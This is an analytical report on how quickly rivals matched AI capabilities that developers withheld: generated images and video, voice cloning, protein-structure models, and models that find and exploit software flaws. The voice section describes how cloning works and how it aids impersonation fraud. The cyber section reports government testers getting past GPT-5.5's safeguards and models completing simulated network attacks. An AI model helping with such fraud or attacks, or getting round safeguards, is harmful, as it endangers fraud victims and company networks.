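OpenAI announced the chatbot model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and showed that it could generate images itself. Until then, ChatGPT had passed image requests to a separate generator. A model that produces both text and images can draw on the whole conversation, so a user can ask for the same character in a new scene or for one detail to change. OpenAI began releasing GPT-4o's text and image-reading features that same day, but withheld image output until 25 March 2025, 316 days later.

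Google was the first large rival to offer the feature. It opened image output in Gemini 2.0 Flash to developers on 12 March 2025, 303 days after OpenAI's demonstration and 13 days before OpenAI's own release. Like the feature OpenAI had shown, Gemini could edit a picture over several turns. Its finished images were generally worse than OpenAI's, so matching OpenAI's quality took at least 303 days.

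Among models with public weights, Alibaba's Qwen-Image is a reasonable match. It came out in August 2025, almost 15 months after the demonstration but just over four months after OpenAI released the feature. Alibaba reported, based on its own results, that Qwen-Image beat OpenAI's image model on standard tests of following a prompt. Qwen-Image is mainly an image generator, so it matches OpenAI's feature better at producing images than at conversing about them.

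OpenAI's samples in 2024 were hard for outsiders to judge. With the 2025 release, OpenAI labelled many of its pictures with how many attempts it had chosen them from, which people need to know to make a fair comparison.

### Video

Meta announced Make-A-Video on 29 September 2022, and Google announced Imagen Video six days later. Both companies published papers and short clips but did not release their models. In March 2023, less than six months after the announcements, Alibaba's ModelScope project released a text-to-video model with public weights. Its developers reported a better FID than Make-A-Video's, but this is weak evidence, for the reasons already given. Runway, an American company, opened its Gen-2 video generator to the public in June 2023, eight to nine months after the announcements. A fair estimate is that rivals took six to nine months to match the two models, but confidence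 is low because outsiders could never run either one.

OpenAI first showed Sora on 15 February 2024, with clips of up to a minute, when most rival systems produced only a few seconds. It put Sora on sale 298 days later, on 9 December. By launch dates alone, rivals took about four months to match it, and three companies opened competing services before Sora went on sale. The Chinese company Kuaishou launched Kling in early June, at first mainly for users in China, and the American company Luma opened Dream Machine to everyone a few days later. Runway's Gen-3 Alpha reached paying customers at the start of July.

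The most useful comparison comes from Meta, which announced its own video model, Movie Gen, on 4 October 2024 and did not release it. Meta's paper reports what raters thought of Movie Gen's clips beside those of four other systems. The lead in this table is the percentage of comparisons that Movie Gen won minus the percentage it lost:

| System | Open to the public | Time after Sora was shown | Movie Gen's lead |
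|---|---|---|---|
| Luma Dream Machine | June 2024 | 4 months | 61 points |
| Runway Gen-3 Alpha | July 2024 | 4½ months | 35 points |
| Kling 1.5 | September 2024 | 7 months | 4 points |
| Sora, published clips | December 2024 | 10 months | 8 points |

If Movie Gen was only slightly better than Sora and Kling 1.5, those two were probably close to each other, while Luma and Runway were some way behind. Rivals would then have taken about seven months to match Sora, not four. This argument is indirect, and Meta had a stake in the result.

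The chosen-sample problem is also at its worst here, because Meta could use only the Sora clips that OpenAI had published. Those clips may have made the model look much better than it was. Shy Kids, a Toronto group that made a short film with early access to Sora, estimated that it generated about 300 times as much footage as it kept. No one could settle the question in December, because OpenAI sold a newer and faster version, Sora Turbo, instead of the model it had shown in February. If an ordinary Sora clip from February was much worse than the published ones, the first version of Kling may have matched Sora after all, 112 days after OpenAI showed it.

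The first comparable video model with public weights was probably HunyuanVideo, which the Chinese company Tencent released on 3 December 2024, 292 days after OpenAI showed Sora and six days before Sora went on sale. Tencent's raters preferred HunyuanVideo to Runway's Gen-3 and to a later version of Luma's model, but Tencent did not test it against Sora. HunyuanVideo needed far more memory than most home computers have, so it did not bring video generation to ordinary home computers as Stable Diffusion had done for images.

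Movie Gen is unusual because it had almost no lead when Meta announced it. Kling 1.5 was already on sale, and raters showed almost no preference between the two, so the matching time for silent video is close to zero. HunyuanVideo followed 60 days after the announcement. Meta had also shown Movie Gen adding sound that matched the action. The clearest rival for video and sound together is Google's Veo 3, which went on sale in May 2025, seven and a half months after Meta's announcement.

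## Voice cloning

Voice-cloning software uses a few seconds of a person's speech to produce a recording in which that person seems to read any given text aloud. Between January 2023 and June 2024, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI announced four such systems that the public could not use. The start-up ElevenLabs opened a cloning service to everyone 18 days after the first announcement and months before the other three. The matching time for those three is negative because a similar service was already public when they were announced.

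### What the developers withheld

Microsoft's VALL-E, announced on 5 January 2023, could clone a voice from a three-second recording. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that works much like GPT-3, but on sound. A compression program turns each second of speech into 75 sets of eight codes, and VALL-E learned to predict these codes from 60,000 hours of English audiobooks. Given a short recording and a new text, it generates codes that fit both the voice and the text, and a decoder turns them into sound. The generated speech can keep the speaker's emotion and the echo of the room in the recording.

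A rival needed few resources to build something similar. Microsoft used 16 Nvidia chips, a ready-made compression program and an existing collection of audiobooks, and it published its method.

Wang and colleagues warned that people could use VALL-E to impersonate someone or to fool systems that identify people by voice. They did not say this was why the model was kept private, but SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that it was. In June 2024, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) were a little more explicit in *VALL-E 2*, calling the new model "purely a research project" that Microsoft had no plans to build into a product or open to the public. They named the same two dangers and wrote that a version for real-world use should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a detector for synthetic speech.

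Meta announced Voicebox on 16 June 2023 but withheld the model and code "because of the potential risks of misuse" (*Introducing Voicebox*, 2023). Voicebox could copy a voice from two seconds of audio, work in six languages and remove noise from a recording. The Independent noted that Meta did not name specific harms. Like Microsoft, Meta published its method, and it also described a program that could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech.

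OpenAI withheld less than the other two. Its Voice Engine could copy a voice from a 15-second recording. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) dates the first version to late 2022. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023, and in November offered developers six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor. Customers could hear Voice Engine's speech for months before they knew its name, but they could not choose whose voice it copied.

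OpenAI disclosed its voice-cloning ability on 29 March 2024 and limited it to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) cites the serious risks of imitating people's voices, especially in an election year. Partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial.

### How researchers compare voices

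Researchers usually report three measures. For speaker similarity, a program built to recognise speakers compares the clone with a real recording and gives a score from −1 to 1. For word errors, a speech-recognition program transcribes the clone, and researchers compare the transcript with the intended text:

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

where S, D and I are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in the text. The third measure is the opinion of listeners, who rate how much the clone resembles the speaker and how natural it sounds.

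Wang and colleagues compared VALL-E with YourTTS, an earlier cloning model whose weights were public. Both models copied voices they had not met in training:

| Measure | YourTTS | VALL-E | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker similarity (−1 to 1) | 0.337 | 0.580 | 0.754 |
| Word error rate | 7.7% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Listeners' rating of similarity (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 4.38 | 4.50 |
| Naturalness compared with VALL-E (−3 to 3) | −0.12 | 0 | +0.17 |

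The first and third rows are relevant to different crimes. A fraudster who wants to pass a bank's voice check has to get past automated software, and VALL-E's clones still fell well short of real recordings on that measure. Listeners rated the clones almost as highly as real recordings, which matters more when a fraudster phones a victim's parents.

The ratings come from 40 test sentences and a handful of listeners. On a second set of recordings, with a wider range of accents, VALL-E's advantage over YourTTS in similarity ratings nearly disappeared (3.81 against 3.70, with real recordings at 4.29). That comparison favoured YourTTS, which had been trained on recordings of most of the speakers, but Wang and colleagues also conceded that the audiobooks used to train VALL-E covered accented speakers poorly.

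Meta reported a word error rate of 1.9% and a similarity score of 0.681 for Voicebox. The scores it listed for VALL-E match those Microsoft had published. Voicebox's error rate is lower than Microsoft's figure for real people, so it mainly reflects how clearly the clone speaks, and similarity is the more informative measure. Chen and colleagues reported that VALL-E 2 did at least as well as real recordings on errors, naturalness and similarity. They called this "human parity" but cautioned that the result rested on two sets of test recordings.

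### A rival already open to the public

ElevenLabs launched its public test version on 23 January 2023, advertising voice cloning from samples as short as five seconds (ElevenLabs, 2023). The announcement included no scores of the kind Microsoft and Meta used, and neither company tested its own model against the service, so the service cannot be ranked against their models on quality.

How people used ElevenLabs is the best evidence that it was comparable for the purpose people feared. Within about a week of the launch, Vice found that members of the forum 4chan had apparently used it to imitate Emma Watson, Joe Rogan and others saying racist and otherwise offensive things. Vice noted that the voices were high quality and easy to make. At first, anonymous users could clone voices for free (Fortune, 2023). ElevenLabs responded to the misuse by limiting the feature to people who gave payment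 details.

Whether a clone can pass for the person is a fairer test of a match than whether a program can clone voices at all. By the looser test, all four systems would have had an open match before they were announced. YourTTS, for example, could also copy a voice from a short sample, and anyone could download it before Microsoft announced VALL-E. But listeners in the main test rated YourTTS a full point below real recordings, while ElevenLabs' output was good enough to cause trouble immediately.

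An impersonator of a politician or an actor has hours of recordings to choose from, so it makes no difference whether the software needs three seconds of audio or fifteen. Sample length matters more for private people, whose only public recording may be a voicemail greeting.

With ElevenLabs as the first rival match, these are the results:

| Withheld system | Announced | Matching time |
|---|---|---|
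| VALL-E | 5 January 2023 | 18 days |
| Voicebox | 16 June 2023 | −144 days |
| Voice Engine | 29 March 2024 | −431 days |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | About −16 months |

The result for VALL-E 2 is the least certain. If it was the first system to equal human recordings, Microsoft was withholding a level of quality as well as the ability to clone voices, and ElevenLabs' January 2023 service may not have matched that quality. Nobody has published a test that would settle this.

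### Recording zero and negative times

A negative matching time should be recorded with its sign, because it shows how long the capability had been available when the developer announced withholding it. But it should be left out of averages, because the mean of −431 days for Voice Engine and 189 days for GPT-2, for example, is −121 days, which describes neither case.

How long the public had to wait is a separate quantity. If S is the date of the announcement and E the date when a comparable rival opened to the public, the matching time is E − S, while the wait after the announcement is

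max(0, E − S)

The wait is zero for Voicebox and Voice Engine. Such cases don't belong in a study of how quickly rivals respond to an announcement, because ElevenLabs already offered voice cloning before either model was announced.

VALL-E's 18 days should also be left out of that kind of study, even though the figure is greater than zero. ElevenLabs had spent 2022 developing its models, and early testers were using the service daily by the time it launched. The 18 days only separate two public announcements, so the matching time is effectively zero.

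The sign of the lag can also change with the start date. If the count starts in late 2022, when OpenAI first developed Voice Engine, ElevenLabs followed between three weeks and four months later. OpenAI may well have had the technology first, and the lag is −431 days because it waited more than a year to announce it. Any developer that delays its announcement long enough will produce a negative lag, so it is best to record both results for Voice Engine.

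### What withholding could still achieve

By March 2024, a developer could not keep voice cloning from the public by refusing to sell it. Fortune (2024) reported that several start-ups already sold it, and that authorities in New Hampshire were investigating robocalls imitating President Biden before the state's primary. A commentator for GZERO Media argued that OpenAI did not need a limited trial to understand the risks, because criminals had already demonstrated them.

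OpenAI also meant its preview as a warning, which, unlike a restriction, does not depend on being the only supplier. It wanted banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities, governments to consider protecting people's voices, and the public to learn what such software can do. It wrote that people needed to understand this "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not". The warning's value depends on whether anyone acted on it, and people had already had much the same warning from the robocalls.

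A better argument for restraint is that a release could have given many more people access. ElevenLabs reported more than a million registered users in June 2023, four days after Meta announced Voicebox. OpenAI could have offered cloning to far more people by adding it to ChatGPT. Even if a capability is already available to anyone who looks for it, it may do more harm when it is added to an app that people already use. Nobody has measured how large this effect would have been.

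A company may also withhold a system to keep its own product out of a scandal. Withholding it does this no matter what rivals sell, so a negative matching time fits this motive better than the hope of keeping a capability scarce. The timing does not prove this motive, since a developer may instead believe that it should not add to a harm it cannot stop.

Microsoft's conduct suggests that it objected only to uncontrolled cloning. In November 2023, seven months before it declined to release VALL-E 2, it opened a preview of Personal Voice. *Azure AI Speech launches Personal Voice in preview* (Liao, 2023) describes the service as a way for customers' apps to let users create an AI version of their own voice. It needed a one-minute sample, according to Microsoft's *What is personal voice (preview) for text to speech?*, whereas VALL-E needed three seconds.

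Withholding Voice Engine disadvantaged people with legitimate uses for it. Doctors at a Rhode Island hospital group used it to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, working from a video she had made for a school project. Other patients could not get Voice Engine, but they could use ElevenLabs, as could fraudsters. The availability of ElevenLabs therefore reduced both the protection that came from withholding Voice Engine and the harm to legitimate users.

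Meta had published the weights of its earlier language and chat models, so outsiders might have expected it to publish Voicebox's too. Meta still had reason to keep them private despite ElevenLabs's service, because ElevenLabs offered only hosted access and could cut off abusers.

### Open weights and later releases

It is uncertain when an open model first matched the withheld ones. By the end of 2023 the start-up Coqui had published the weights of XTTS, which could clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, but it is unclear whether XTTS equalled VALL-E or Voicebox. A safer latest date is 25 August 2025, when Microsoft itself published VibeVoice, which generates up to 90 minutes of conversation among up to four speakers. If VibeVoice copies a voice as well as the withheld models did, an open model matched VALL-E within 963 days, Voicebox within 801 and Voice Engine within 514.

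Eleven days later Microsoft removed the code. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) explains that the company had found people using the tool in unintended ways. Others had already copied the code. In 2026 Microsoft's own Hugging Face page still offered the smaller version's weights, and Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* offered a larger version that an outside contributor had converted for a widely used software library. When Microsoft released a faster VibeVoice model in December 2025, it supplied a fixed set of voices to reduce the risk of deepfakes and asked anyone who wanted another voice to contact the company.

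Microsoft has not released either VALL-E model to the public, and Meta seems never to have released Voicebox. But on 2 June 2026 Microsoft began selling MAI-Voice-2, a much stronger successor to its earlier commercial voices. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) describes cloning a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio, a feature limited to customers who apply and can show the speaker's consent. In Microsoft's test, 45.5% of listeners preferred the generated speech, 44% preferred real recordings and the rest had no preference.

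More than a year after OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, BGR found that only a short list of partners could use it. By late 2026 OpenAI offered something very similar under another name. Any API customer can create a voice by describing it, but only "eligible customers" can copy one from a recording, and the speaker must first read out a set sentence of consent. Its competitor xAI is less restrictive and lets users of its web console create up to 30 custom voices for free from clips of up to two minutes.

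## Scientific models

Laboratories can check a scientific model's predictions, whereas the quality of a cloned voice or a generated picture is a matter of personal judgment. Models of proteins have the longest record. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists want programs that predict it from the amino acid sequence.

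DeepMind built the best-known of these programs, AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs built a successor, IsoDDE. An academic rival came close to AlphaFold 2 in six and a half months. Rivals matched AlphaFold 3 at one task in four months, but took about two years to match it more generally. By December 2026 no system available to outsiders had matched everything Isomorphic reported for IsoDDE. DeepMind was preparing a paper on AlphaFold 2, and with AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE there was a drug business to protect. These reasons explain the withholding better than fear of misuse does.

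### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

On 30 November 2020 the organisers of CASP, a contest that takes place every two years, announced that AlphaFold 2 had won by a wide margin. Entrants predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can train a model on the answers. The main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the program places within one ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their measured positions, and the other terms allow errors of two, four and eight ångströms. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100. Scientists usually treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

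DeepMind did not publish the program or a full account of it at the time. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington then built its own system, RoseTTAFold. GeekWire describes the laboratory's findings as building on DeepMind's work. The laboratory posted a paper on 15 June 2021, 197 days after the contest results, and opened a free server that month. Callaway reported in Nature that by mid-July about 500 people had used the server to predict the shapes of more than 5,000 proteins.

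RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, but better than anything else that outsiders could use. It passes the test used for GPT-2, which is to beat the developer's next weaker model, but that test is lenient here because DeepMind's previous system dated from 2018. For biologists who could accept somewhat worse predictions, the matching time was 197 days. No rival matched AlphaFold 2's full accuracy before DeepMind published the code and weights on 15 July 2021, 227 days after the contest.

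DeepMind submitted its manuscript to Nature on 11 May, five weeks before the RoseTTAFold paper from Baker's laboratory first appeared, so the rival paper cannot explain why DeepMind wrote its own. Three days after the RoseTTAFold paper appeared, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote on Twitter that a full paper was under review and that open-source code and free access would come with it. Outside scientists had known little about the timetable until then. Nature published the manuscript before editing it, on the same day that Science published the RoseTTAFold paper. RoseTTAFold probably hastened Hassabis's promise, and perhaps also the last few weeks of the publication process.

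### AlphaFold 3 and the protest

On 8 May 2024, DeepMind and Isomorphic described AlphaFold 3 in Nature. The model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include many drugs. The companies published no code or weights but offered a web server for non-commercial use, limited to ten predictions a day according to the student-run GGR Newsletter. DeepMind said the server balanced access for researchers against its commercial interests, according to a Nature report quoted by Human Progress. Isomorphic was already using the model to develop drugs.

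Scientists objected that they couldn't test the claims. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper for Nature, never got the code despite repeated requests, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He and nine other scientists protested in a letter to the journal that the level of disclosure suited "an announcement on a company website". Nature's policy requires authors to make their code promptly available. By 28 May the letter had more than 1,000 signatures, according to an opinion article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology.

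DeepMind relented after about 500 signatures. Pushmeet Kohli, one of its research leaders, promised on social media that academics would be able to download the model within six months. Nature responded on 22 May with an editorial, *AlphaFold3* (2024). According to ASBMB's summary, the journal argued that publishing peer-reviewed work from private companies promotes the sharing of knowledge, in effect preferring a paper without code to no paper. The ASBMB article welcomed Kohli's promise but noted that a social media post bound neither DeepMind nor Nature.

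DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code on 11 November 2024, 187 days after the paper and almost exactly when it had promised. Goddard (2024) reported the release in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, a post to a mailing list for users of molecular software. Anyone could use the code non-commercially. Academics had to apply for the weights, which took two or three days, and companies could not get them.

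### The open rivals to AlphaFold 3

Two rivals were public before DeepMind's own release, and more followed:

| Model | Developer | Date | Time after AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Under 4 months |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 months |
| Boltz-1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | November 2024 | 6 months |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 (paper) | 8 months |
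| OpenFold3 | Group led from Columbia University | 28 October 2025 | Over 17 months |

DeepMind probably released its code when it did because of the protest rather than HelixFold3 or Chai-1, since Kohli had set the deadline before either model came out.

Whether these models matched AlphaFold 3 depends on the task. On PoseBusters, a test of placing small molecules in proteins, Chai-1 succeeded about 77% of the time and AlphaFold 3 about 76%, according to IntuitionLabs' *Comparing AI Biology Foundation Models*, which draws on Chai Discovery's own materials. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues claimed that Boltz-1 was as accurate as AlphaFold 3 and released its weights, training code and data. Companies can use OpenFold3 to develop drugs, which AlphaFold 3's terms forbid, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

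The early rivals did much worse with antibodies, the immune-system proteins that many modern medicines are based on. The usual measure, DockQ, scores how closely the predicted contact between two molecules matches the real one, from 0 to 1. A prediction above 0.23 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is high quality. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Hua, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 164 recently published antibody structures. Boltz-1 made acceptable predictions 25.0% of the time, OpenFold3 21.9% and Chai-1 16.7%. A 2026 version of Protenix reached 50.0%.

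*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 scored 47.7% on the same collection. The two teams set up their tests differently, but their scores for Protenix differed by only four points. AlphaFold 3's lead of more than 20 points over the three weaker models is too large for the difference in set-up to explain.

Jang and colleagues also ran four models under the same conditions on FoldBench, a broader test. These are the percentages of predictions that were at least acceptable:

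| Model | Antibody and target | Protein and small molecule | Protein and protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 52.4 | 61.2 | 74.1 |
| Protenix, 2026 version | 47.6 | 62.7 | 74.5 |
| ESMFold2 | 52.4 | 64.3 | 75.9 |
| OpenDDE | 59.4 | 55.3 | 74.1 |

ESMFold2 equalled or beat AlphaFold 3 in all three columns. The American research institute Biohub (2026) released it on 27 May 2026, 749 days after the AlphaFold 3 paper. AlphaFold 3 still made medium- and high-quality antibody predictions in a few more of the 170 cases.

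Rivals therefore took about four months to match AlphaFold 3 on small molecules and about 25 months to match it across these tasks. The second figure could be about 14 months, because Tamarind Bio's *A New Best Structure Prediction Protocol* puts IntFold, a model from mid-2025, level with AlphaFold 3 on FoldBench. It ranks HelixFold3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix lower. However, Tamarind sells access to such models, and it later wrote that many models said to match AlphaFold 3 had scored lower than advertised in independent tests.

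OpenDDE, the last model in the table, shows why models should be compared using the same set-up. On FoldBench's antibody cases, it scored 59.4% in the test by Jang and colleagues, 70.0% in its developers' own test and 76.1% in Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*. Tamarind compared its result with an older published score of 47.9% for AlphaFold 3, which gave OpenDDE a lead of 28 points. When Jang and colleagues ran both models, the lead was seven points. Someone who compares a new run with an old published score can easily mistake a change of method for progress and date a match too early.

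### IsoDDE

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs published a 27-page report on IsoDDE but kept the system for itself and its partners. The company claimed that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of Runs N' Poses, a test of proteins and small molecules unlike those in the training data, and succeeded in about half of those cases. It also reported 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 on a set of 334 antibody cases. According to the company, IsoDDE predicted how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein more accurately than the physics simulations chemists normally use, and found hidden pockets where a drug could attach.

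Mohammed AlQuraishi, who led the work on OpenFold3, called Isomorphic Labs' system an advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *An AlphaFold 4*. He was most impressed by its results on unfamiliar molecules. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said the company had no plans to reveal how the system worked. Isomorphic has a clear commercial reason for secrecy, because its agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis could be worth billions. The company still described the system as proprietary when it announced $5 billion in funding on 17 November (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

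Outsiders cannot confirm Isomorphic's results. The blog post *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* notes that the company does not even offer an interface through which other researchers could test the system. A scientist cited by Patsnap also pointed out that Isomorphic's report does not explain how the company separated its test cases from its training data. Test answers easily leak into training data when models predict binding strength, and if some did here, the score that rivals are trying to match is too high.

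The day after Isomorphic's announcement, its competitor Deep Origin (2026) congratulated it on "catching up" with docking results that Deep Origin had presented at a conference in August 2025. If Deep Origin was first, the matching time for this one ability could be negative, as it was for Meta's Voicebox. But the evidence is a rival's press release, and presenting results at a conference does not make a system available to others.

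OpenDDE was the first prominent open model aimed at IsoDDE, but it is at best a partial match. Aureka AI Research published the model's weights on 3 July 2026, 143 days after Isomorphic's report (OpenDDE, 2026). Training took six weeks on 400 chips and another week on 64 newer ones. Hua and colleagues claim "IsoDDE-level" accuracy in their abstract, but write in the body of the paper that a gap remains on antibodies. They also do not claim to have optimised the model for placing small molecules or ranking how strongly they bind, the abilities that had most impressed people about IsoDDE. In the common test above, OpenDDE was worse with small molecules than AlphaFold 3.

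Two years after AlphaFold 3, the open models that Jang and colleagues tested had not passed it on the hardest part of Runs N' Poses, which covers unfamiliar small molecules. AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 28.9% of cases, ESMFold2 in 27.8% and Protenix in 21.1%.

A stronger candidate was Tetra-1 Preview, which the Chinese start-up SimpleX opened for trial use on 10 November 2026, 273 days after Isomorphic's report. Tetra-1 is a language model that alternates between reasoning in words and building a protein structure, then checks the structure and revises it. *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Tetra-1 succeeded in 53.1% of the hardest Runs N' Poses cases. SimpleX also ranked it ahead of IsoDDE on FoldBench's antibody and protein–protein cases.

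These are SimpleX's own results, and the lead over IsoDDE on the hardest cases is only about three points, which a difference in set-up could produce. In one demonstration, Tetra-1 was given the sequence of PTP1B, a protein involved in diabetes, and a sentence about a hidden pocket, and it predicted the right shape in four rounds. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because PTP1B is a classic drug target and a language model's training data may have included descriptions of that pocket.

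If SimpleX's scores hold up, Tetra-1 is the first rival model to match IsoDDE's structure predictions, after 273 days. SimpleX has reported no comparable result for binding strength, and its trial service does not count as an open match. IsoDDE as a whole was therefore still unmatched on 5 December 2026, after 298 days. Any average can include those 298 days only as a minimum.

### Public data and shared tests

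Rivals could follow AlphaFold 2 and 3 largely because they had access to the same experimental data. Journals generally require laboratories to deposit the structures they measure in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. Developers commonly train on structures released before the end of September 2021 and keep later ones for testing. Chatbot developers have no comparable shared archive of correct answers.

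Developers of open models also reuse one another's work. OpenDDE's developers drew on code from Protenix and on training data that OpenFold3 had released. Jang and colleagues combined the internal calculations of four finished models without retraining any of them, which raised OpenDDE's score on antibodies from 59.4% to 68.2%. Each open release makes the next one easier to build. University researchers have a strong reason to keep releasing, because they build careers on work that others can read and use.

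Contests such as CASP make exaggeration harder because entrants submit their predictions before they see the answers. Most later comparisons lack that protection. Runs N' Poses and FoldBench use published structures, and developers usually run the tests on their own models. New measurements help. In August 2026, the OpenBind project released 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules attached, along with an open model (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*).

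IsoDDE had fewer of these features. Isomorphic had tried to get private structures from drug companies, and Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda wrote on X that nobody outside Isomorphic knew how much such data had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-1 and its successor, told Scientific American that he doubted the data was essential, because his own team was still making gains with public data. If Corso is right, open developers can catch up by improving their methods, but if private data did matter, they may have to pay for years of new laboratory work.

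The scientists who protested in 2024 also had leverage because DeepMind wanted its paper in Nature, which had a policy on code. Isomorphic published the IsoDDE report itself, so no journal editor could ask it to release anything. This somewhat supports Nature's argument that companies might otherwise share less. Other developers have also become more secretive. Patsnap lists several recent private models, including Chai Discovery's Chai-2, whose predecessor people could download. The academics behind Boltz founded a company in January 2026 that could raise venture capital, according to *Open source protein models*.

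### Leaving out dangerous data

Some developers of biological models publish the weights but leave certain data out of training. EvolutionaryScale excluded data on viruses and toxins when it trained the open version of its protein model ESM3, released in 2024. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its DNA model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Both developers wanted the public models to be poor at tasks that could help somebody create a dangerous virus.

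Here the developer tries to prevent the released model from ever acquiring the ability, whereas in the other forms of withholding the ability already exists. Rivals therefore have no announced capability to match, and there is no start date for measuring how long they took. The method suits developers who want to publish weights, because it does not depend on monitoring users afterwards. But it makes the model less useful to a scientist studying one of the excluded viruses for a vaccine.

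Outsiders have restored some of the ability that developers withheld from at least one open scientific model by leaving out training data. Leaving out data may still deter people with little skill or money.

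## Models that find and exploit software flaws

An attack on a computer system either works or fails, so testers can compare hacking models more objectively than chatbots or video generators. British and American government testers also had access to models withheld from the public, which outside researchers lacked in most earlier cases. Their results show that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview within 23 days, but not the stronger version that Anthropic had given its partners. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that similarly capable open-weight models had arrived, but most of the evidence suggests that none had equalled Mythos Preview by 5 December, 242 days after its announcement.

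### GPT-5.5 after three weeks

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but restricted access to it, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public later that month. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on 95 tasks that require recovering hidden text by breaking into a test system or taking a program apart. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that on the hardest tasks, rated "expert", the average success rate was 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The difference is within the margin of error. Anthropic's weaker Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%, so GPT-5.5 would also pass the kind of test used for GPT-2.

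To test whether a model could carry out a whole attack, not just separate tasks, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. No other model had completed it. The network had no defenders or alarms, so the result applies to poorly protected companies.

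GPT-5.5 can count as a match despite its safeguards against malicious use, because a skilled attacker could probably have used most of its capabilities at launch. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a way around the safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked.

Anthropic and OpenAI had been working at the same time, as with ElevenLabs and VALL-E. OpenAI was already finalising a similar model on the day Anthropic announced its own, and it had collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5. The 23 days from Anthropic's announcement to AISI's comparison therefore do not measure how fast OpenAI could build such a model.

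### The stronger version of Mythos Preview

On 13 May AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy of the model saved later in training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI now gave GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones as 3 in 10, one more than it had reported in April.

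These numbers alone are weak evidence that the newer version was better than GPT-5.5. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times between them, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes luck less likely, because GPT-5.5 had failed every attempt there.

Harder tests provided better evidence. Anthropic said that when it announced Mythos Preview, no public test of writing exploits (working attacks on a flaw) was difficult enough to measure the model properly. Two good models will score similarly on a test that is too easy for both. Over the following weeks, academic researchers released two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and the research group Epoch AI combined them with about a dozen others into a single index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026)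 concludes that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

Epoch AI also identifies the checkpoint tested in May as the version that Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April. The checkpoint that GPT-5.5 equalled was an earlier internal version. News coverage treated the May results as an improvement, and Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities. People who said in April that OpenAI had caught up were right about the version AISI had tested, but Anthropic was withholding a newer one.

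The claim of a match within three weeks is therefore too broad. GPT-5.5 gave the public most of the capabilities that had caused alarm, including the ability to take over an undefended company network from start to finish, but selected organisations were using a better model.

Epoch estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If scores had kept rising at the rate seen since early 2025, the best model would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of trend. A rival that makes a similar jump can match a model much sooner than the model's lead over the trend suggests, while a rival below the trend will need longer.

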